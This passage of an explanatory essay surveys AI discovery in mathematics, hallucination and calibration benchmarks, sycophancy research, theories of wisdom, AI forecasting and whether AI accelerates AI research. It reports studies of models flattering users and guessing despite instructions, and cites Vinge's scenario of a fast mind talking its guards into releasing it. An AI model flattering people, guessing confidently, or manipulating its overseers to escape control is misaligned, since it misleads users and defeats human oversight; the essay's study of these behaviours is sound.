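In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that certain computing problems have no fast solution. This was closer to what Wolf had asked for. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that experts widely believed the hypothesis and that hundreds of papers depended on it. The disproof comes with a Lean proof, and a group that includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis is examining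 it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. If the disproof holds, the model has contradicted its textbooks. But it may not have needed the courage that Wolf admires in Copernicus, because a model that has to prove or disprove a statement can try both and has no reputation to lose.

### Who chose the question?

People chose most of the problems that models have solved. Erdős posed his problems decades ago, and mathematicians had already decided the answers would matter. The Anthropic roundup describes a physics result from February 2026 with the usual division of labour, in which people identified the problem and a model simplified and generalised the formulas.

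Sometimes the hardest part of a discovery is choosing the problem. In August, OpenAI announced ten results from Astra, including a proof that nonsofic groups exist, which settled an old question in algebra. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi relays a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable then proved it too, in their ordinary chat windows. The ability had been available before Astra, but apparently nobody had asked for the proof. Astra's success also gave people a hint that the problem could be solved.

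Models may have begun to choose questions as well. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions in OpenAI's October manuscripts were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them, and suspect the model did. According to Infobae, OpenAI didn't reply when the magazine asked. The company could settle this by publishing its prompts and the thousands of problems on which the model failed, as Sutherland has called for.

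Even if the model posed some of them, a new question isn't necessarily a good one. A program could produce a million new questions about prime numbers, and most would be dull. Mathematicians value a problem partly because working on it leads to methods they can use elsewhere. So far, they have had trouble learning from the manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes an expert who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

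### Teaching a machine's ideas to grandmasters

Chess offers some hope that people can learn from a machine's discoveries. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game without studying human play. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas missing from human games. They looked for patterns of internal activity that went with particular choices of move. To make sure each pattern could be taught, they checked that a weaker program improved after studying positions that illustrated it. They also discarded patterns they could reconstruct from human games.

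Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining ideas. They studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since there were only four players and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Some of AlphaZero's moves broke principles that chess players learn early, for example by sacrificing a queen for an advantage that appears only much later.

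AlphaZero developed these ideas without any store of human knowledge. So insight doesn't require a large store of human writing, at least where a program can test its ideas as easily as it can in chess.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Most scientific ideas are much more expensive to test. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas for research on language models from 49 experts with ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A panel of 79 experts, including some of the 49, scored the ideas without knowing which came from the model. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the experts' ideas averaged 4.84.

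The model did this partly by producing many ideas. The researchers had it write 4,000 on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. Models show the same repetitiveness when they keep comparing time to a river. It limits what a company would gain by asking for 40,000 ideas.

A year later, the same team tested whether the ideas worked. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out an idea picked at random, then wrote a short paper about it. New reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell more for the model's ideas than for the experts' on every measure, including novelty and excitement. The model's lead disappeared, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures.

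The first reviewers had seen only a plan, and it's easy to make a plan sound original. An expert who has seen similar experiments fail may leave out the most exciting version. The 2024 model's training data covered far more experiments than any of the experts had read about, but published papers rarely describe the many attempts that failed. Training on more of these papers wouldn't fill that gap, but running experiments might. Both studies used the same model, which is now two years old, so today's models may well do better.

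A newer test suggests that the difficulty remains. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on work that competes with their own. Still, the agents fell short even though they didn't have to choose the questions.

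In biology, the argument is about how much a model contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. A research group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Claude may have mostly helped to work out an idea that was already in the findings, or it may have seen something in them that the group had missed, as Swanson did with the papers on fish oil. Only a full record of what the group told Claude, and when, would show which happened.

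## Does knowing more lead to better answers and wiser judgement?

A model that has learned more can answer more questions correctly, but it may still give more wrong answers than a model that has learned less if it guesses more often when it doesn't know. Coverage is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct, so questions it declines don't count. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence will be correct.

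Suppose pharmacists ask two models, Bold and Careful, the same 100 questions about doses. Bold has learned 70 of the answers and guesses the other 30, getting three of them right. Careful answers only 50 questions and gets one wrong. Both attach 98% confidence to every answer they give.

| | Bold | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 | 49 |
| Wrong | 27 | 1 |
| Unanswered | 0 | 50 |
| Coverage | 73% | 49% |
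| Accuracy | 73% | 98% |
| Stated confidence | 98% | 98% |

Bold knows far more than Careful but gives 27 times as many wrong answers. If Bold marked its 30 guesses as guesses, the pharmacists could ignore them and would still have 70 reliable answers, more than Careful can offer. Bold's extra knowledge is useful only to someone who can tell which answers are based on it.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, explain such made-up answers in two stages.

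The first stage is the initial training on text. To produce only true statements, a model would need to be able to tell true ones from false ones. Kalai and colleagues proved that the two abilities are linked, roughly like this:

share of a model's statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements it would misjudge

The right-hand side refers to sorting a mixture that is half true and half false. If somebody's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can only toss a coin, so it misjudges half of these statements. The formula then gives an error rate of nearly 100%, as it should, because a guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times out of 365. (The full formula also subtracts two terms, which are small when each question has many wrong answers and the model is well calibrated.)

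A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many facts a model has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird will be a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. More text would help with some of these people, but it would also add new people who are mentioned only once.

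Correcting some mistakes requires a better method instead of more facts. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one D.

A model could avoid inventing birthdays by admitting that it doesn't know them, and developers try to teach this after the initial training. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because the tests on which developers compete reward it. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. Of ten popular tests they checked, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth could give some, but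 might still score an honest admission below an answer with invented details.

They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model that has a probability p of being right can then expect this score if it answers:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t, meaning the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 50% makes the penalty 1 point, 75% makes it 3 (the paper gives 2, apparently by mistake) and 90% makes it 9. With no penalty, Bold scores 73 and Careful scores 49. With a penalty of 1 point, Careful leads by 48 to 46, and with a penalty of 9 points it leads by 40 to −170.

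The mathematics shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under the usual scoring rules, but it can't show that those rules are the main reason models guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But that training relied heavily on which answers people preferred, so people's preference for confident answers might explain the change just as well. Companies also choose their own training rewards, so they could penalise wrong answers even if public tests don't.

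### What happens when wrong answers cost points

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test that penalises wrong answers. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, ranging from law to software, and models couldn't look anything up. The instructions told them to answer only if they were confident, and that it was better to decline than to be wrong. One question asked for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. An answer of 25 counted as partly right and 28 as wrong. The overall score is:

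index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it answered wrongly, only partly correctly, or not at all.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on the index, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, more than twice as many as the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku, but scored lower on the index because it guessed so often. It did so despite instructions not to guess, which supports the view that models learn to guess in training.

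Models have improved a lot since. The highest share of right answers was 57% in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. In early September it was 67% and the best index was 44, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience*. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon led the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at the start of November.

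The table compares three pairs of models. Some figures, including all the shares of wrong answers, were calculated from the published rates, so they are approximate.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 63% | 19% | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Original | 51% | 7% | 44 |
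| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 54 |

The rates for Astra and Argon come from Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*, which gives Astra a hallucination rate of 51%. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives 54%, which would lower Astra's index by about a point. With either figure, the two models have almost the same index, but Astra gives more correct answers than Argon and more than twice as many wrong ones.

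Fable and Carbon are real examples of Bold and Careful. Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, about three-quarters of Fable's and over nine-tenths of Carbon's were right. For every 100 questions, Fable gave 9 more right answers than Carbon but also 17 more wrong ones. So Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. This is surely true of drug doses but may not be of crossword suggestions.

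Knowing more can still reduce mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in 2025, had the same 88% hallucination rate as its predecessor but answered more factual questions correctly, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Suppose a model with that rate improves from 40% right to 55% right. Its share of wrong answers falls from 53% to 40%, even though it is no more likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly.

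The hallucination rate can mislead when taken alone. A very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%, and a model that declined every question would have had a rate of zero. The rate can also rise as a model learns. If a model gets 80 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 10, its rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to the 10 it declined, its rate rises to 100%, although it makes no more mistakes. It therefore makes sense to look at both coverage and mistakes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the share of right answers now makes up 10% of the company's overall ranking of models, and avoiding hallucination another 5%. This goes some way towards the change Kalai and colleagues wanted in the main rankings, beyond just adding specialised tests.

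Most people use chatbots that can search the web, so a closed-book test understates how many questions these chatbots can answer. But nothing prompts a model to search if it doesn't detect a gap in its knowledge. Jackson and colleagues argue that even a model with modest knowledge can work well with search tools if it uses them at the right times. They add that knowledge makes searching easier, since a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may look for the wrong thing.

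Pooling what many copies learn gives them knowledge of more subjects, but if their training has rewarded guessing, every copy will guess. Comparing their answers can still help expose a guess. Someone who asks several copies for Kalai's birthday and gets several different dates has good reason to doubt them all. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the copies may share a mistake.

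### Telling people what they want to hear

A model can also have the right answer and abandon it to please someone. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that chatbots often gave up correct answers when a user asked whether they were sure. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them over a correct one. Developers train models on such preferences, so models can learn to flatter.

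Flattery is more harmful when people ask for advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that leading models endorsed users' actions much more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also had people discuss a real quarrel with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who got flattery became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated the flattering answers better and trusted the flattering model more.

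Companies now publish flattery scores for new models, but they choose which models to compare them with. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Zvi complains that Google's safety report compares Argon with one older model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. He considers the flattery scores the clearest example of this.

More knowledge could make a flattering model worse, because it would find better arguments for whatever the user already wanted to do.

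### What is wisdom?

Someone deciding whether to leave a steady job to look after a parent needs both correct facts about pensions and care homes and good judgement about what matters and what to do. That judgement is roughly what people mean by wisdom, though philosophers have disagreed for over two thousand years about what wisdom consists of.

In Plato's *Apology*, the oracle at Delphi says that nobody is wiser than Socrates. This puzzles Socrates, so he questions politicians, poets and craftsmen, and finds that they believe they know things they don't. He decides that he is wiser only because he doesn't make that mistake. Bold lacks this kind of humility. But wisdom must take more than this, because a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would avoid the same mistake without being wise.

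Another view, that wise people know a great deal, best fits what Aristotle called theoretical wisdom, an understanding of the deepest truths. He noted that philosophers such as Thales had it and were still ignorant of what was good for them. To live well, he thought, people need practical wisdom, which is good judgement about how to act in particular situations. Young people can be excellent at geometry, he wrote, but not practically wise, because that takes experience. Today's models can settle open problems in mathematics but have never had to live with the results of a decision, so they fit this description well.

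Robert Nozick gave a modern version of the practical view in *The Examined Life* (1989). He described wisdom as what people need to understand to live well and cope with life's central problems. Such understanding is also a kind of knowledge, so whether wisdom requires knowledge depends on which kind is meant. For example, a person could understand how to comfort a grieving friend and still believe that the sun goes round the earth.

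Psychologists have tried to turn these ideas into something they can measure. In Berlin, Paul Baltes and Ursula Staudinger defined wisdom as expert knowledge about how to conduct and understand life. They gave people short dilemmas, such as a fifteen-year-old girl who wants to get married right away, and asked them to think aloud about what she should consider and do. Trained raters then scored the transcripts on five criteria:

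- knowledge of facts about human life
- knowledge of ways to handle its problems
- awareness of the circumstances in which people live
- acceptance that people have different values
- recognition of uncertainty and ways of dealing with it

People who say only that no girl should marry at fifteen get a low score. They score higher if they also ask whether the girl is seriously ill, has lost her parents or lives in a culture where early marriage is normal. A high score requires factual knowledge, but someone who only recited statistics on teenage marriage would do badly on most of the criteria.

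Robert Sternberg's *A Balance Theory of Wisdom* (1998) puts more weight on aims. In his theory, a wise person uses what they know, much of it practical knowledge that nobody taught them explicitly, to serve a common good. This means balancing their own interests against other people's and those of the wider community, in the short and the long term. It also means judging when to adapt to a situation, when to change it and when to leave. A swindler who understands people extremely well isn't wise by this definition, because he uses that understanding only for himself.

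In *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020), Igor Grossmann and colleagues concluded that most researchers accept two components of wisdom. One is a set of habits for managing one's own thinking, such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives and adapting to the context. The other is moral aspiration, such as concern for the common good.

Of these accounts, only the simplest form of the second, that wisdom is extensive knowledge, implies that knowing many facts is enough to be wise. Thales is a good counterexample to it. The Berlin criteria and Sternberg's theory do require some knowledge, so a machine that learns more has more of what it needs to be wise.

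Grossmann and Ethan Kross found good evidence in 2014 that wise judgement takes more than knowledge. They asked people to imagine that their own partner, or a friend's partner, had been unfaithful. People reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem. They were more willing, for example, to admit what they didn't know and to look for a compromise. The difference disappeared when people thought about their own problem as an outsider would. People had the same knowledge of relationships either way, so the difference came from how they used it.

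### Can a machine manage its own thinking?

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi, Yoshua Bengio, Grossmann and colleagues (2024) argue that AI most lacks metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. They see wisdom as a way to handle problems that calculation can't solve because the goals conflict or too much is uncertain.

One way people handle such problems is with rules of thumb, but these can contradict each other. "Look before you leap" is good advice for buying a house, while "he who hesitates is lost" is better when a child has run into the road. People therefore also have to recognise which kind of situation they are in, whether they know enough to act and whose view they haven't considered. Johnson and colleagues think that AI systems have become good at using strategies but struggle to manage them. They expect that improving this would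 make machines more reliable in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand, better at cooperating and safer.

Some later evidence supports them. In the memory tests by Asawa and colleagues, agents often kept to an early belief after feedback showed it was wrong, which is a failure to monitor their own thinking. But the drop in wrong answers from GPT-5 to Carbon shows that models can get much better at recognising when they can't answer a question correctly, at least for questions of fact. Developers made that progress in a year, so metacognition may not be a permanent weakness.

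Metacognition alone would also leave out good aims, which are half of what Grossmann's 2020 group considered essential to wisdom. A swindler may be excellent at noticing his own mistakes and seeing things from his victims' point of view. A machine with the same skills would be more capable but not wiser, unless its aims were also good.

### Judging advice by how it reads

People already rate machines' moral advice highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed American adults pairs of explanations of why an action was right or wrong, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4. Without knowing which was which, people rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every quality, including trustworthiness and intelligence.

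A stronger test compares models with an expert. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to answer letters to The Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Members of the public rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

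These ratings measure how wise the advice seems to a reader, as the word "perceived" in the title indicates. None of the raters had to follow the advice, and nobody checked how things turned out for those who did. In the experiments on flattery, people preferred the answers that left them less willing to mend a quarrel, which shows that advice can appeal to people without being wise. Style may also have raised the ratings. Language models write fluently and mention several points of view almost by default, which would impress most readers whether or not the advice suited the case.

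Trained raters using the Berlin criteria would be harder to impress, but they also judge only words. The dilemma about the girl who wants to marry has been in print for decades, along with an example of a high-scoring answer. A model trained on that text could produce a similar answer without any judgement. Psychologists face a milder version of this problem with people, since someone can talk wisely about a stranger's marriage and still handle their own badly. A better test would compare how people were doing a year or two after taking advice from either a model or a person.

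### Forecasts that events can check

Forecasting contests don't have this weakness, because forecasts are scored against what actually happens. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants gave probabilities for questions such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. AI systems also came second and fifth. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs the contest, had reported that people were still ahead and projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027.

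Scoring rules for forecasts usually reward honesty about uncertainty. A common one, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening:

| Forecast | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
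| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

In forecasting, claiming certainty scores worse than admitting complete ignorance, and giving the true probability scores best. But on a test with no penalty for mistakes, a confident guess loses no marks. Success at forecasting is therefore strong evidence that a machine can deal well with uncertainty, one of the five Berlin criteria.

The winner of a single contest with hundreds of entrants is bound to have had some luck, but the result fits with others. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on a changing set of questions. This is a high standard. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

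Stories of winning bets are weaker evidence, partly because most people who bet with AI and lost won't have made the news. Hindustan Times reports that a developer of the forecasting system Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He used AI tools, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, so it is unclear how much he decided himself.

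The systems' success seems to owe a lot to how much they can read. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is by a forecaster who works with Preseen and so has an interest in its reputation. He nonetheless thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's because it lacks the feel for how things tend to go that comes from living. But he says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's electoral board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

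He now believes judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to think. People often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, while a machine can look up how often similar events have happened and work through the details. This is a serious argument for Hinton's side, because if enough information can replace judgement in forecasting, it may be able to replace it elsewhere.

Better reading is only part of the explanation. According to Hindustan Times, the best systems add special methods to ordinary language models. Some have models from different companies research parts of a question and debate the answer, which may reduce the problem of models all giving similar answers. Developers can also have a system predict a past event using only the information available beforehand, then change its instructions and try again. The system can practise on the same event many times,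 while people who already know the result can't.

Telling the Future compares the contests so far to exhibition matches, and warns that the systems are sometimes overconfident or make mistakes with probability. They may also do worse on the questions that matter most for decisions. A mayor cares less about whether crime will rise next year than about whether it will rise if the city hires fewer police. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI was still behind the best people on these questions but would improve gradually. They were preparing a new test.

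Like Gerhard's general with his AI adviser, the mayor would still have a decision to make even if the forecasts were perfect, because they wouldn't settle whether the savings were worth any extra crime.

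## How far can speed make up for weaker thinking, and what should forecasters assume?

AI forecasting systems owe much of their success to reading far faster than people, but speed helps only a mind that can use what it reads. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight.

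Vinge did see some value in speed. He imagined a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly than he does, which gives him almost two years for every minute that passes for them. Vinge argued that the prisoner would sooner or later think of some advice that got the guards to set him free. Speed helps the prisoner because he would find a way out eventually anyway, whereas the dog would still have only a dog's abilities after its thousand years. Today's language models are like the prisoner at some tasks and like the dog at others.

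In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms a superhuman mind could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any person or existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer. Hinton's pooled copies would be the collective form, at least at first.

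Bostrom claimed that each form of superintelligence could in time produce the other two. A fast human-level mind, for example, could spend centuries of its own time working out how to build a cleverer one. The claim doesn't apply to Vinge's sped-up dog, because Bostrom's speed superintelligence can already do everything a person can. It also leaves open how long the process would take, which is what most forecasters want to know.

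### What a million-fold speed-up buys

Chess shows how little speed adds when possibilities multiply. A player typically has about 35 legal moves. To look two turns ahead, a program that examines everything has to consider 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions, and each further turn multiplies the work by 35. If each step has b options, a program that becomes S times faster can look this much further ahead in the same time:

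extra steps = log S / log b

A million-fold speed-up therefore adds only 3.9 turns when there are 35 options. With 6 options it adds 7.7.

Better choices about which moves to examine can achieve more. Once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies. If it guesses well enough to examine the best moves first, this shortcut lets it cut the effective number of options from 35 to about 6, roughly the square root of 35, without missing anything.

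| Program | Turns ahead after 1.8 billion positions | Turns ahead if it runs a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Examines all 35 options | 6 | 9.9 |
| Examines the best moves first | 11.9 | 19.6 |

The selective program looks further ahead than the one that examines everything, even if the latter runs a million times faster.

However, the formula assumes that nothing signals progress along the way. A combination lock with six dials has a million possible settings, so someone who can only try the handle may need a million attempts. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 60 attempts are enough. Work with feedback at every step is like the clicking lock. Someone who works a million times faster could open a clicking lock with a million times as many dials in the same time. Most research falls between these two cases, because a failed experiment often gives a hint about what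 to try next.

Speed also can't help a search that leaves out the answer. A program that tests whole numbers one after another will never find the number whose square is 2, however fast it runs. This is a simple version of the dog's problem. A better mind might think of trying fractions, find that they fail too, and invent a new kind of number.

### Results improve with thinking time

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, are the best evidence that more time can make up for some lack of cleverness. OpenAI introduced o1, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. The company's charts showed the model's scores on a mathematics exam rising fairly steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the computing per question.

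An invented exam of 100 problems, in four groups of 25, shows why a curve might have this shape. On each attempt, a model has a 1 in 10 chance of solving each problem in the first group, 1 in 100 in the second, 1 in 1,000 in the third and no chance in the fourth. Something also has to recognise a correct answer.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 19 |
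| 100 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 75 |
| 100,000 | 75 |

At first, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of solutions. Then the gains stop, because the model can't solve the remaining problems. Someone who saw only the first four rows might expect the model to solve everything with 100,000 attempts.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate roughly how much extra thinking time matches a given gain in ability. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. They estimate that a one-point gain helps as much as 16% to 35% more computing while the model works. Ten times as much computing would then match a gain of 8 to 15 points. The upper figure is nearly the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February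 2025. But the estimate comes from 2023 data on older models and combines two studies of different tasks, so it may be far off for current models.

GPT-6 Astra solved more of the Erdős problems with extra attempts, while four other models solved none on the same initial budget. These results suggest that extra time still helps and that the model still matters.

### Steps that nobody can hurry

Faster thinking doesn't make an experiment run faster. Suppose a research project takes ten days, of which eight go on thinking and two on waiting for an experiment. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, it takes about 12 minutes instead of eight days, but the experiment still takes two days. The whole project runs only about 5 times faster:

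speed-up = 1 / (slow share + thinking share / thinking speed) = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/1,000) ≈ 5

If thinking takes up 80% of the time a project needs, even infinitely fast thinking couldn't make the project more than 5 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives an example from inside the company, where Claude now writes code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck.

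In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei discussed the same limit under the name "marginal returns to intelligence". He asked how much extra intelligence adds when other things stay the same, much as economists ask how much an extra worker adds to a harvest on a fixed amount of land. Progress in biology is also limited because cells take time to grow, some data don't exist, and clinical trials have to follow the law. Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Even so, he expected biology to advance only about ten times as fast, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain from thinking 100 times faster would mean that steps that can't be sped up account for about 9% of the original time.

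But that share isn't fixed. A scientist who can think for a simulated year before each experiment may find that half the experiments are unnecessary. In the ten-day project, this would cut the waiting to one day and raise the speed-up from 5 to almost 10. Copies can also run several experiments at once if they have the equipment. Amodei expected clever systems to find more ways around the obstacles over time. But some waiting is unavoidable. As Anthropic's report points out, more intelligence can't reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades until those decades have passed.

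### Content or architecture?

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about where a mind's power comes from. Hanson thought it came mainly from content, the vast number of useful facts and methods a mind collects over time, and less from architecture, the mind's overall design. He therefore expected many organisations to improve AI gradually and trade what they learned, so that none would get far ahead.

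Yudkowsky thought that architecture mattered most. A fairly small set of changes separates human brains from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. He thought a few deep insights might likewise make a machine much better at collecting content. If the machine could then redesign itself, each improvement would help it find the next. He called this recursive self-improvement, and thought it might let one project overtake the rest of the world very quickly. The idea extends a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

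Later events have given each of them some support. Language models became capable largely by training on enormous amounts of human writing, while their basic design changed fairly little after 2017. Several companies also have models of similar ability. These facts fit Hanson's view. AlphaGo Zero fits Yudkowsky's better, because it overtook every human player without studying any human games.

The gap in data efficiency between people and models may be the best current argument for Yudkowsky's view. If researchers found out how brains learn from so little data, models might improve suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that an AI system good only at improving test scores might, while trying to raise them, come across a way to learn from few examples and keep learning in use.

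### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others have applied the copying argument to AI research. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they argue that fully automating this research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the leading models. They accept that limited hardware, diminishing returns or tasks that are hard to automate could prevent an intelligence explosion.

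Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on its own research. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that the company added to its products and tools. Engineers were adding 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI.

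The models do best when the goal is clear. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Research judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and had models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. So the models can often improve on an expert's mistake, which is useful but falls well short of having better judgement than the expert.

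In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026), and was confident that faster growth in computing hadn't caused it.

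This is the strongest evidence so far that faster work by machines has led to faster progress, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it would help others go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

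The report also shows that people's impressions of their own productivity reveal little about overall progress. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, most of the individual gains must have failed to carry over to the finished models, which improved only about twice as fast.

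### How strong is the loop?

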